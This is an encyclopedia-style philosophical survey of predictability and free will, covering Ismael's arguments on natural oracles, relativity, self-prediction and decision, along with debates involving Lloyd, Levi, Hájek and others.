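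Avi's failure has a simpler explanation. Her guess is itself a physical event, so in a deterministic world with the same laws, she could have guessed differently only if the past had been at least slightly different, as Hoefer said of Mary's choice. Each possible guess would therefore have followed from a different past, not from the same one as Dorst's story suggests, and would have been wrong about the past that led to it.

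Avi's error is also more likely to be about the positions of some particles than about the laws, since one flash barely affects the best summary. As a matter of logic, there is still no past state that leads to both a correct guess and a working device. But that is the same kind of fact as *p* = not-*p* having no solution, and Garrett and Joaquin seem right that explaining it requires no special view of laws.

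### Defiance and freedom

In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael (2016) applies the puzzle to people. She asks readers to imagine adopting a policy of doing the opposite of whatever anyone tells them they will do. Deterministic laws don't prevent them from following this policy, and she suggests that this ability gives "a concrete, practical sense in which our actions are free".

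In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) tries to disprove the idea that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable and so leaves room for free will. Rummens and Cuypers's equations support him on unpredictability, since an observer outside the universe can still predict everything that happens in it.

Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for freedom. The light box makes every forecast it receives false, but nobody thinks it is free. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you don't lose your freedom by helping. They suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the forecasts they hear, even in a deterministic universe.

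Self-government describes people better than defiance does. The box can respond to a forecast in only one way, which its wiring determines. A person who hears that she will get up at six can consider the forecast alongside her other reasons. She may get up because she has a train to catch, or stay in bed to annoy the forecaster. She can do this because she is a self-governing system, and she would still be one if nobody had ever predicted what she would do.

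## Why nothing inside the universe can know everything that fixes the future

The light box can make a forecast false only if the forecast reaches it. There might still be a natural oracle that does not reveal its forecasts, where a natural oracle is a part of the universe able to predict all future events from what it knows of the past. In the second part of her 2019 paper, Ismael argues that determinism gives us no reason to think a natural oracle is possible. Deterministic laws yield predictions with certainty only when combined with the total state of the universe, and she thinks nothing inside the universe could ever have that information.

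### A list that might be incomplete

A list of every event in the history of a Newtonian universe up to noon doesn't determine what happens a fraction of a second later. Ismael asks whether any solution of Newton's equations contains everything on the list but not the later event. We can construct one by adding something that isn't on the list and that changes the forces at the right moment.

In the billiard table example, our list might describe the single ball at the start. We used that description to calculate that the ball reaches the right cushion after 1.5 seconds. But the list could also be true in a universe where another ball flies in from elsewhere and hits the first one after 1 second. Listing everything within a very large distance wouldn't help, because one of Hoefer's "space invaders" could always come from further away.

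The calculation works only if we add that the list is complete, so the total state has to include everything there is at a time and the fact that there is nothing else, which philosophers call a totality fact. An observer who finds another ball still can't observe that there are no others anywhere. In Ismael's words, a subsystem "could go on collecting information forever" without being in a position to determine the total state. The completeness of a list also isn't an event, so it can't cause anything, including a button press on the light box.

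Gravity complicates the argument because, in Newton's theory, every mass pulls on every other mass instantly. An unlisted star would already be pulling on the listed ones, and a perfect record of their motions would usually reveal it. Dorst makes a similar point when he imagines a predictor guessing that its list is complete because any missing forces would probably have shown up by now.

Dorst also worries that the argument proves too much. It seems to imply that nobody can know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100,000 tonnes, because nobody has looked everywhere. But good evidence can amount to knowledge without entailing what we know. Dorst seems right about this, though Ismael needs only a weaker claim, that no collection of observations entails its own completeness. This is enough to rule out Laplace's intelligence, which was supposed to be certain of the future, but not a predictor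 that is very likely to be right.

### What can reach a decision

In special relativity, unlike in Newton's physics, nothing can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. An event's past light cone contains all the events from which a signal could have reached it. One second before the event, these fill a sphere centred on it with a radius of 300,000 kilometres. Two seconds before, the radius is 600,000 kilometres. If we draw space as a flat sheet and time as the vertical direction, these regions form a cone with its tip at the event. A second cone opens upward from the same tip and contains everything the event could affect. The event can't affect or be affected by anything in the rest of spacetime, which physicists call its absolute elsewhere.

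In a deterministic theory of this kind, the complete contents of any slice through an event's past light cone fix the event. We no longer need to know that the rest of the universe is empty, because nothing from outside the slice could reach the event in time.

This sounds like good news for a natural oracle, but the oracle has to make its prediction before the event. Suppose that a diner will decide one second from now whether to order the fish, and consider the state of the world one second ago. Signals from that moment have had one second to reach her, so the part of it that she could know about is a sphere with a radius of 300,000 kilometres. By the time she decides, signals will have had two seconds, so the events that could affect her decision fill a sphere with a radius of 600,000 kilometres. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight:

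(600,000 / 300,000)³ = 8

No signal from seven eighths of the relevant volume has therefore reached her yet. The moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, is in this outer part. If a lamp on the moon flashed one second ago, she can't have seen it yet, but its light will reach her in about 0.3 seconds, in time to influence her order.

Starting from an earlier state of the world doesn't solve the problem. For a slice *s* seconds in the past and a decision *t* seconds in the future, the unseen share of the volume is

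1 − (*s* / (*s* + *t*))³

If the slice is a year in the past and the decision is still one second away, the unseen share is only about one part in ten million. But the unseen layer is still 300,000 kilometres thick, and its volume is far larger than before because it now surrounds a sphere a light year in radius. A single signal from that layer could make the prediction wrong.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, use "At the Core", a 1966 story by Larry Niven, to illustrate the problem. Using an alien ship that travels faster than light, the story's hero discovers that the centre of the galaxy has exploded. Deadly radiation is on its way to Earth, where the sky still looks normal. No warning can overtake the radiation, which travels at the speed of light.

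At each moment of a person's life, more events lie in their past than at the moment before. Ismael writes in her 2023 chapter, "As one gets more future, one also gets more past." When an oracle has to enter its forecast before the light box flashes, some of the events that could affect the flash are always outside its past.

### Three senses of determinism

Ismael distinguishes three claims that people tend to treat as one and call determinism. The last column of the table gives her verdict on each claim for Newton's mechanics and for electromagnetism in special relativity.

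| Sense | What it says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local micro-determinism | What an open system does depends only on its initial state and the outside influences that reach it | Holds |
| Laplacean determinism | The state of the universe across any complete slice of space fixes its whole future | Holds |
| Causal determinism | Earlier events necessitate every event | Fails |

She holds that local micro-determinism implies Laplacean determinism because the universe has no surroundings that could influence it. But a person, a frog or a mountain does have surroundings, and its own past doesn't determine what influences will reach it from outside.

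Ismael's definition of causal determinism doesn't quite capture what fails. Every event in the larger sphere around the diner happened before her decision, according to all observers, however they are moving. Together with the laws, those events necessitate the decision, so earlier events do necessitate it in the plain sense of the words. Relativity rules out the more specific claim that all of those events lie in the past of some single point before the decision. Ismael's argument against oracles still works, because an oracle about to make a prediction is always at some particular place and time.

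### Information from the future

Ismael also claims that information about the total state of the universe would be information *from* the future, which she compares to what a crystal ball would provide. She contrasts this with information *about* the future, which people get by applying laws to what they know of the past, as when astronomers predict an eclipse. Nobody could get information *from* the future that way.

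We could supply what the diner is missing by describing either the outer layer of the sphere as it was one second ago or everything that will reach her from outside during the next second. Ismael treats the two descriptions as interchangeable because we can use the laws to derive one from the other. If the diner knew about the outer layer now, she would know what was about to arrive, although nothing in her past determines it.

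Ismael argues that relativity does not support the natural objection that the lamp on the moon has already flashed and its light is on the way. Suppose an astronaut passes the diner's table at this moment, flying directly away from the moon at four fifths of the speed of light. For the astronaut, the flash happens slightly after the two of them meet. Neither the astronaut nor the diner is mistaken, because events in the absolute elsewhere have no objective order in time relative to here and now. Ismael suggests that relativity makes space more like time, since we can't think of distant regions as simply there but not yet in view. The more common description is that relativity makes time like space.

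Nobody ever sees the total state, even in old age. Ismael imagines looking back on her 80th birthday at the slice of her past light cone at the time of her birth. That slice would contain enough to fix every outside influence on her life, and it would look as if her life couldn't have gone any other way. But it would leave out events too far away to have affected her. A view of the whole of space would have to combine what is visible from the far end of every possible path through spacetime.

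The phrase "information from the future" is partly misleading, because the information reaches the diner in her future but the flash itself is in neither her future nor her past. Ismael's 2019 account has a related problem, because she explains "fixed" both as "lies in the causal past" and as "impervious to action". The flash isn't in the diner's past, but nothing she does now can affect it, so it is fixed in the second sense but not the first. Ismael is more careful in her 2025 reply to the commentaries, where she says that we can't count events in the absolute elsewhere as either past or future.

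### Data gathered afterwards

Rovelli admires Ismael's account of the open future but thinks the relativity argument misses what bothers physicists about determinism. They already know many concrete reasons why nobody can collect enough information to predict the future, so another seems redundant to them. They are puzzled that the full data about an earlier region of spacetime, even if gathered much later, are compatible with only one subsequent act. Historians could in principle reconstruct everything in the larger sphere around the diner and deduce that she would order the fish, even though nobody had the data at the time.

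Ismael accepts the deduction. She agrees that a slice across the past light cone of her death, taken long before she was born, would fix everything she ever did. But she denies that her actions were *already* determined while she was still deciding what to do. In relativity, "already" only makes sense if it means "in the past light cone of the person deciding", and that light cone never contained the whole slice. She says the future is completely open looking forward, but looking back it seems it couldn't have gone any other way. She calls this a "puzzling fact" and doesn't explain it further.

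This is a good answer to people who think the past settled the choice in advance, but Rovelli's objection doesn't depend on that claim. The diner's order follows from the contents of the larger sphere, and she controls none of them, because the inner part is in her past and the outer part is too far away for her to affect.

In her 2023 chapter, Ismael considers a similar argument that an agent's future follows from her past light cone and the outside influences that will reach her, neither of which she controls. Ismael replies that the outside influences don't by themselves determine what the agent does, because deliberation in the agent's brain regulates their effect on her behaviour. That is true, but the argument already includes the present state of the agent's brain, because that state is a product of her past light cone. Ismael expects the discussion to turn to this point. She describes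 the chapter as a "ground-clearing exercise" that moves the problem of free will out of physics and into philosophy.

Ismael also thinks relativity answers what she considers the strongest version of the Consequence Argument, which she takes from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. This version says that a person can do something only if she does it in some possible world with exactly the same past and laws. If "the past" means the past light cone, relativity meets this requirement, since the diner's exact past is compatible with her ordering the fish or the soup. But if the diner orders the soup in such a world, it is because something different reached her from outside during that second. Ismael's own account implies that mountains and oceans meet the corresponding requirement too, and nobody thinks this gives them control over anything.

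Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that the relativity point is enough to make anyone free. Ismael agrees, and says she deliberately kept the word "freedom" out of the body of "The Open Universe". She used relativity there only to answer people who think that, because the past physically fixes the future, the future can be open only in the sense that we don't know it.

### Closed universes

Rovelli's second objection is that the puzzle would return in a box with perfectly isolated walls, or in a suitable closed universe. Space in a closed universe is finite but has no edge, like the surface of the earth. If light has had time to cross all of it, an observer's past light cone contains a complete slice of the universe, so no unseen layer is left to produce surprises.

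General relativity, in which matter curves spacetime, describes closed universes. Determinism is less secure in this theory than in special relativity. *Determinism and General Relativity* (2020) examines global hyperbolicity, a condition that physicists and philosophers commonly think determinism requires. Roughly, the condition is that spacetime has a slice that every possible path of an object or signal crosses exactly once. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, such as those with time loops, don't satisfy it. The paper discusses whether to impose the condition, derive it from weaker assumptions or look for a justification in physics beyond general relativity.

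Ismael thinks that even where determinism holds, an observer in a closed universe can't be sure of having seen everything. She relies on a theorem that David Malament conjectured and Manchak proved in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* She explains that we can take all the regions that observers in one universe could have seen and fit copies of them into another universe with a different overall structure. An observer therefore can't tell from the evidence which of the two universes is the real one. This is the problem of the incomplete list again, in curved spacetime. Manchak (2025) says that the universe would remain unknowable even to someone who had every possible observation from every place and time.

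McCoy (2017), in *Prediction in general relativity*, argues that such results don't limit prediction, and that people who think they do are using an implausible idea of what a prediction is. The results may concern what observers can know, but he considers it misleading to call them results about prediction. His view fits ordinary practice, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse without first proving what shape the universe is.

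### Forecasts that are nearly certain

Ismael could reply to Rovelli's example of the isolated box as she replied to Adlam about time loops, by saying that no real process is completely isolated. But this would only show that forecasts about the box can't be perfectly certain. Suppose we put the light box in a deep bunker, where something from outside reverses its output once in a million trials. A forecaster who knows the wiring and sees which button someone else has pressed will be right 999,999 times in a million without knowing anything about the moon. The forecaster doesn't need exact measurements either. Dorst points out that we could design a device to turn on its green light whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range.

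If the forecaster has to press the button that matches the forecast, the score is reversed. The forecast is now wrong 999,999 times in a million, and right only when something disturbs the box. Unseen distant events can't explain these failures, because they make a difference in only one trial in a million. The forecasts fail because they are inputs to the box. Ismael says that a full resolution of the puzzle must explain both why there are no natural oracles and how predictions interfere with what they predict. Interference explains almost all the failures of forecasts that would otherwise be nearly certain.

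Light that hasn't reached people yet isn't what makes them harder to predict than boxes. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, and hardly anything that arrives from farther away than that changes what someone orders for dinner. A forecaster who knew enough about the diner's brain and the restaurant might therefore be almost certain of her order a second in advance. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller note that nobody can collect and process even the microscopic facts within reach, and that our ancestors couldn't either when the human sense of time evolved. They think these practical limits already explain as much about why the future seems open as our inability to predict it ever could. Since Ismael thinks a choice can be open even when it is predictable, the relativity argument helps her mainly against opponents who claim that a person's own past makes her next choice certain.

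## Why an agent's prediction of its own choice turns into a choice

Suppose a diner's order is easy to predict, and she has all the evidence about herself that anyone else has. Ismael argues that she still can't use this evidence as an onlooker would, because if she seriously tries to predict her order, she ends up choosing it. Ismael's whole case for the open future depends on this claim, which in turn depends on distinguishing interference from ignorance and disturbance, two more familiar obstacles to knowledge.

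### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

In her reply to the commentaries, Ismael explains the difference mainly through examples. If something blocks your view, you don't know what is behind it, but what is there doesn't depend on what you believe. This is ignorance, and you may be able to find out what is there by walking around the obstacle.

Disturbance occurs when a measurement changes the thing it measures. A cyclist who checks a tyre lets some air escape while connecting the gauge. Someone who opens the fridge to find out whether the light is on may switch it on. In both cases there was a fact beforehand that the measurement didn't show. If the gauge reads 3.9 bar and the cyclist knows that connecting it lowers the pressure by a tenth of a bar, she can work out that the pressure was 4.0.

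When a prediction interferes with the outcome it describes, there is no earlier fact for the predictor to recover. For example, if a pollster publishes an election forecast that changes how people vote, she is trying to predict the result after publication. That result includes the forecast's effect, so she can't correct for the effect by subtracting it.

Ismael also compares interference to reaching for an object floating in water and pushing it away in the process. The comparison is a little misleading because the object was somewhere before anyone reached for it, so the case is closer to the tyre than to the election.

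### A computer that answers questions about its own answers

Ismael illustrates the purest form of interference with an imaginary computer that stores everything people know and is supposed to display the true answer to any factual question. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", its answer isn't "no", so "yes" is false. If it displays "no", its answer is "no", so "no" is false too.

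The computer fails to answer the question correctly because displaying an answer changes which answer is true, not because it lacks information. Another computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

This resembles the sentence "This sentence is false", but the word on the screen is also a physical event with effects of its own. If an engineer decided that the question has no true answer, the same would have to go for questions about those effects, such as what a camera filmed on the screen or what someone in the room told other people about it. Ismael sees no general way to stop the problem from spreading. The problem arises only because the computer has to give a true answer to every yes/no question.

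Now suppose someone asks the computer which word it is about to display. "Yes" would be a true answer, and so would "no" or "giraffe". This is positive interference, since displaying any answer makes it true. The instruction to tell the truth was enough to settle questions about monkeys, but here it doesn't rule out any answer, so something else has to select the word.

The word may also have useful effects. Suppose a caretaker opens a window whenever the screen shows "hot", and the computer aims to keep its processors cool. It can then answer "hot" to get the caretaker to open the window, and its answer will be true. Ismael writes that a computer in this position can choose the answer "whose interference effects it prefers". She thinks people are in the same position when they ask themselves what they will decide.

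### The regress

Suppose the diner is undecided between the fish and the soup, and tries to predict her order from the evidence alone. Her order depends on her decision, so she has to predict the decision first. She remembers that she chose the fish on eight of her last ten visits, and concludes that she will choose it again with probability 0.8.

This prediction adds to the evidence she started with. It may make her think it's time for a change, in which case she should now predict the soup. But that prediction is new evidence too. Perhaps it reminds her that she regretted being adventurous last time, so she goes back to predicting the fish. Each prediction is based on everything she knew before she made it, but not on the prediction itself.

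In a similar example from an encyclopedia entry called *self prediction*, Jones predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. The diner might instead think "the fish, as usual" and be happy with that, so the regress needn't go on for long. But whether her prediction is stable depends on how she responds to it, which is what she was trying to predict. If she accepts it, she has decided on the fish.

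### Where preference takes over from evidence

In her 2007 paper, Ismael compares decisions to promises. When people sincerely say "I promise to pay you back", they make it true that they have promised, even if they never pay. She calls such acts performances, and suggests testing for them by adding the word "hereby". People can say "I hereby promise" or "I hereby decide", but not "I hereby digest my lunch".

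Someone sketching a building has to look at it to get the sketch right, but someone making a decision has nothing comparable to check. If a diner says "I decide to have the soup," her statement is true if she sincerely settles on the soup. The same holds for the fish, so she will be right whichever dish she settles on, though she can't truly say both.

The figure of 0.8 therefore doesn't constrain her. If she settles on the soup, it is true that she has decided on it, however unlikely this was beforehand. The waiter doesn't have this freedom, and if he remembers her last ten visits but still writes down "soup" before she speaks, he will probably be wrong. Ismael stresses that only the person deciding has this freedom, and only while she is deciding. If the diner guesses in the morning what she will choose in the evening, or tries a week later to remember what she chose, she can be as mistaken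 as the waiter.

Because the truth doesn't determine the diner's answer, she needs another way to reach one. Ismael says that "Will I do this?" becomes "Should I do this?", which leads the diner to ask what would happen if she did something else. In a note to her 2019 paper, Ismael suggests that preferences are simply what guide answers when evidence can't.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) also separates the question of what you will do from the question of what to do by the reasons relevant to each. The diner's eight fish dinners are evidence about what she will order, but they are a reason for her to order fish only if they also show that she enjoys it.

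This helps with a puzzle that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised in 1957. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. Anscombe saw that people defend the first with evidence and the second with reasons for acting, but she found the matter "rather mystifying". Ismael answers that forming an intention to take a walk makes it true that one has that intention and makes the walk more likely. She adds that "I'm going to get old" would be a better example of a prediction, since the thought of being sick can make a person sick.

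It also explains why the diner can't just wait to see what she decides. A detective can wait for a laboratory report because other people are working on it. If the diner stops considering the menu and waits for her decision, it probably won't come, and as Ismael says, "without a decision, there is nothing to see". People do sleep on a choice and wake up with a clear preference, but they still have to act on it. Waiting may settle what the diner eats, if the kitchen closes and she goes home hungry, but she won't have made a decision.

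### Whether a decision is a belief

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, objects to the idea that decisions are beliefs that make themselves true. Her example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. According to Ismael and the philosopher James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she decides to go to bed. Fernandes calls this kind of belief self-constituting, because the belief is the decision rather than its cause. She quotes Ismael (2012), who says that evidence about one's own pending decision is "irrelevant because I cannot be wrong".

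Fernandes replies that such a belief is justified only after Tamsin has formed it, if at all. Before then, Tamsin has no evidence that she will decide to go to bed, and may have evidence that she won't. She isn't justified in forming a belief just because it would be true if she held it. People usually can't believe things at will, so the account seems to assume an ability it doesn't explain. If Tamsin has that ability, Fernandes says, it explains her apparent freedom more directly than any exemption from needing evidence. Fernandes finds more promise in the view that people seem free to themselves partly because they don't yet know what they will decide.

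This is a good objection to treating a decision as a belief, but Ismael can give up that claim and keep most of her argument by relying on her own comparison of decisions with promises. A promise is an act, and people can promise at will. If a decision is also an act, Tamsin can decide to go to bed because she needs the sleep, and her having decided is then her reason for believing that she has. Evidence about her habits still couldn't have made her wrong about what she was deciding.

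A drawback of this change is that Ismael can no longer explain choice entirely in terms of beliefs and what makes them true. Something in Tamsin has to weigh sleep against the book and decide between them. In a self-governing system, the deciding subsystem does this.

### Allowing for a weak will

A decision guarantees only that one has decided. Ismael notes that deciding to make a delicious mushroom risotto doesn't always produce one, and that one person's decision to save the developing world is much less reliable. An agent who wants to know what will happen therefore has to consider how reliably her decisions produce what she intends.

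Ismael recommends that an agent treat her decision as a free variable, one whose value she sets rather than looks up. For each option, the agent works out how probable the outcomes are if she chooses it. She then makes her choice and updates her expectations to include it.

One of Ismael's examples is a person choosing between exercising five days a week and three. She gives no figures, but suppose that weak will defeats the five-day plan 40 per cent of the time and the three-day plan 10 per cent of the time. Suppose too that when a plan fails, the person gives up exercise altogether. If a month of the five-day plan is worth 10 to her, a month of the three-day plan is worth 8 and giving up is worth nothing, the calculation is:

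P(keeps to the plan | decides on five days) = 0.6, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6

P(keeps to the plan | decides on three days) = 0.9, so the expected value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

She should choose three days, even though she would prefer five if she could rely on herself. Once she has chosen, she can be certain that she has decided on three days and 90 per cent confident that she will do it.

She never needed to know how likely she was to choose either plan, but her brother does if he wants to predict her month before she has decided. If he thinks she will choose five days with probability 0.7, he should give a full month of the five-day plan a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Once she tells him her decision, he can drop the 0.7 and use the same figures as she does.

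The figures can be misleading if something else affects both the decision and its success, as with the plan to get up at six. Ismael accepts that her recipe is "a bit too simple". She thinks decisions feed into predictions rather than trump them, and that the predictions don't constrain the decisions.

The 40 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because many of the failures will themselves be choices. For example, the plan may fail because the person decides to stay at home one wet Tuesday. When she makes the plan, she has to predict that decision, just as her brother does, but on Tuesday she has to make it.

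White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves, so they should take into account the ways they predictably go wrong. White defends this against the objection that people who plan around their own future choices are evading responsibility for them. The defence seems right when the person is making the plan, because the 40 per cent is then a good reason to choose the easier option. But it isn't a reason to stay at home on Tuesday, and if she treats it as one, she is using a forecast of her failure as an excuse for it.

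### Whether a faster computer would help

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd gives a different explanation of why people can't know their decisions in advance. He argues that predicting a decision can take more computation than making it. He models anyone or anything that decides as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that takes in a problem and answers yes or no. He considers deciders with a time limit, and counts a failure to answer in time as a "no". For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee before the time limit has to fight.

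Imagine a table that lists every decider that works within the time limit and its answer to every problem. The top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Suppose a general method of prediction could fill in any square within the same time limit. We could then build a new decider that uses this method to find the diagonal answer for each problem, shown in bold, and gives the opposite. Its answers would begin "no", "yes", "no". It differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the table, so it can't be any of the deciders listed.

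But the table was supposed to include every decider that works within the limit, so the new decider must take longer than the limit. Since reversing an answer takes hardly any time, the delay must come from the method of prediction. So any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts.

Without a time limit, some deciders may never reach an answer. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lloyd extends the proof to show that no general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision. He concludes that it is more efficient for a decider to go through the decision itself than to simulate itself doing so.

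These results show that every general method fails or runs late for some decisions, but not that any particular decision is hard to predict. Lloyd sometimes claims that a predictor needs at least as much effort as the decider on average, but the proof doesn't establish this. An individual choice can take less effort to predict than to make. At Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

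Ismael calls Lloyd's argument "rather peculiar". If people could simulate their decisions quickly, she says, they could look at the result and do something else. The simulation's output would be one more input to the decision, and even solving the halting problem wouldn't change that.

Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates your brain faster than the brain works and presents you with your decision as a "fait accompli", which he thinks would be demoralizing. On Ismael's account, you wouldn't yet have made the decision, because the computer simulated someone who hadn't seen the result. To forecast what you will do after seeing it, the computer needs a prediction that stays correct once you have seen it. If there isn't one, a faster computer won't find it either.

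Her explanation also fits Lloyd's lunches better. He thinks people feel free because they can't work out their decisions beforehand, but his order was easy to work out. If his wife had announced it, he could still have asked for something else.

Still, the two arguments have more in common than Ismael suggests. The new decider in Lloyd's proof takes a prediction of its own answer and does the opposite, as the light box does. Lloyd uses it to show that no method of prediction can be both fully general and fast enough, whereas even a fast method fails against the light box.

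Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give a separate reason to think that speed is irrelevant to free will. They imagine John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain, and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates what he will do. The computer may predict the omelette before John chooses it or some time after breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely can't depend on whether the prediction or his choice comes first.

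They think whether John is the source of his choice depends instead on whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to his memory of his wife. If every successful prediction has to reproduce his thoughts and feelings, they can still be the source of his choice. They conjecture that most computations are like this, but haven't proved it. The safe also matters for Ismael's argument, because it keeps John from seeing the forecast and interfering with it. If someone opened the safe before breakfast and showed him the forecast, he could defy it by making soup.

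Ismael goes too far, however, when she says that the inability to predict one's own decision has "nothing to do with" the lack of a quicker method. Suppose someone is comparing forty pension schemes and will accept whichever one the full comparison favours. If a computer told her that she would choose the seventeenth, and she trusted it to have compared them properly, she would have no wish to defy the forecast, so it would be stable. Only the amount of calculation required would keep her from knowing her choice in advance.

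Lloyd's theorem explains why nobody can count on a shortcut through this kind of reasoning, not even an onlooker who keeps the forecast secret. The theorem doesn't explain the diner's situation, because her order takes very little calculation and the waiter can probably guess it. Interference explains why she still has to decide what to eat after hearing his guess.

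## Whether one can predict a choice while still making it

Deciding what to eat doesn't obviously stop the diner from predicting what she will order. She might think she is 80 per cent likely to have the fish and go on reading the menu. Some philosophers deny that she can deliberate and predict her choice at the same time, a view the American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". They accept that she can estimate what the next table will order, and even what she will order next month, but not what she will order tonight while she is still deciding.

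In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi argues that a diner choosing between the fish and another dish can't, while she deliberates, be certain that she will order the fish or certain that she won't. She can be certain that she will order something on the menu, but Levi treats this as a trivial exception. He also argues that she shouldn't give either dish a probability, not even 0.5. Wolfgang Spohn had defended much the same view in 1977, and thought that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Alan Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that he doesn't find it absurd.

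### A bet on one's own dinner

The best-known argument for Levi's view starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the most someone would pay for it is $7. Her degree of belief in rain is then 0.7. The method works because buying the ticket has no effect on the weather.

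Now suppose someone offers the diner a ticket that pays $10 if she orders the fish, at a price of $9. Let the fish be worth $20 to her and the soup $15, after she has paid the bill. She can order either dish, with or without the ticket:

| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the fish | 20 + 10 − 9 = 21 | 20 |
| Orders the soup | 15 − 9 = 6 | 15 |

At any price below $10, she does best to buy the ticket and order the fish, because she can collect the prize by ordering what she wanted anyway. By Ramsey's measure, she is therefore certain that she will order the fish. But the calculation doesn't depend on how likely she is to order it. She would pay just as much if she had ordered soup on her last ten visits, as long as she prefers the fish tonight.

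Tickets on the soup give stranger results. Ordering the soup costs her $5 of enjoyment, so a ticket is worth buying only if the prize exceeds the price by more than $5:

| Prize if she orders the soup | Price at which she breaks even | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | 0.50 |
| $20 | $15 | 0.75 |
| $100 | $95 | 0.95 |

The last column shows how the size of the prize affects her willingness to switch dishes. It can't show degrees of belief, because she would then have three different ones in the same proposition, as well as being certain that she will order the fish. Spohn, whom Hájek quotes, argues more generally that whether someone accepts a bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain, and that the odds matter only because they affect that gain.

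Levi argues that if the diner did treat her betting price as her probability, she would be certain of ordering the fish. In Levi's view, someone who is certain that she won't order the soup can't regard it as one of her options, so the fish would be the only dish she had to choose from. The same would happen in every other choice. Principles of rational choice are supposed to help people reject worse options, but here those options would be gone before anyone applied the principles. Levi concludes that people shouldn't assign these probabilities while they deliberate. He doesn't think it would be contradictory to have them. The diner could have such a probability without using it to work out the value of her options, but he thinks it would be useless to her.

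### What the bet leaves out

Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. He expects that if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. That doesn't show that he had no degree of belief before anyone offered him the bet, and he thinks the same is true of bets on one's own choices.

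Wlodek Rabinowicz had already concluded similarly in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that when the offer of a bet affects how likely the outcome is, betting behaviour is a poor guide to probabilities, but people may still be able to estimate them. In the same year James Joyce, whose account of decisions resembles Ismael's, replied that Levi's argument shows only that these probabilities are "difficult to measure".

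Rabinowicz also questioned the calculation itself. The diner may be happy to buy the ticket and order the fish as a package, but wary of buying the ticket if she isn't sure she will order the fish. Levi answers that if her order is under her control, she can simply choose the package. If it isn't, for example because her husband is ordering for both of them, she can bet on the order as she would on the weather, but she isn't deliberating about it. This is a fair answer for a diner who only has to speak to the waiter, but it works less well for someone deciding to exercise five days a week, who controls the decision but not everything that happens afterwards.

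The weakest step is the inference from certainty to having no options. Hájek points out that someone can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and that this may be why she is deliberating. She might also doubt that she will choose rationally. And even if she is certain that she won't do something, she may still be able to do it, just as a person who has settled on red wine can still order white.

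Spohn also had an argument that doesn't depend on betting. To choose between the fish and the soup, the diner needs to know what each would be like and how much she would enjoy it. How likely she is to choose either one makes no difference, so Spohn saw no reason to include such a probability in a theory of decision. Hájek replies that probabilities are mainly for describing uncertainty, and a person who hasn't made up her mind is uncertain about what she will do. Some theories of decision also use these probabilities. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, deliberation consists of revising them. A person starts with a probability for each of her options and works out their expected values. She then raises the probability of the options that do better than her present undecided state, and repeats the process until one option has a probability close to 1.

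Hájek also describes a restaurant that offers red wine, red wine followed by port, and a shot of petrol. Someone who hasn't chosen yet can surely judge that she is more likely to have the red wine than the red wine and the port, and that both are more likely than the petrol. This is a very good reason to reject the claim that she can't have any opinions about how likely she is to choose each option. Logic alone guarantees that red wine followed by port is no more probable than red wine, whoever is choosing.

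If people deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to their own options, they also can't assign them to anything they think is connected with the choice. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

### Miss Marple in the garden

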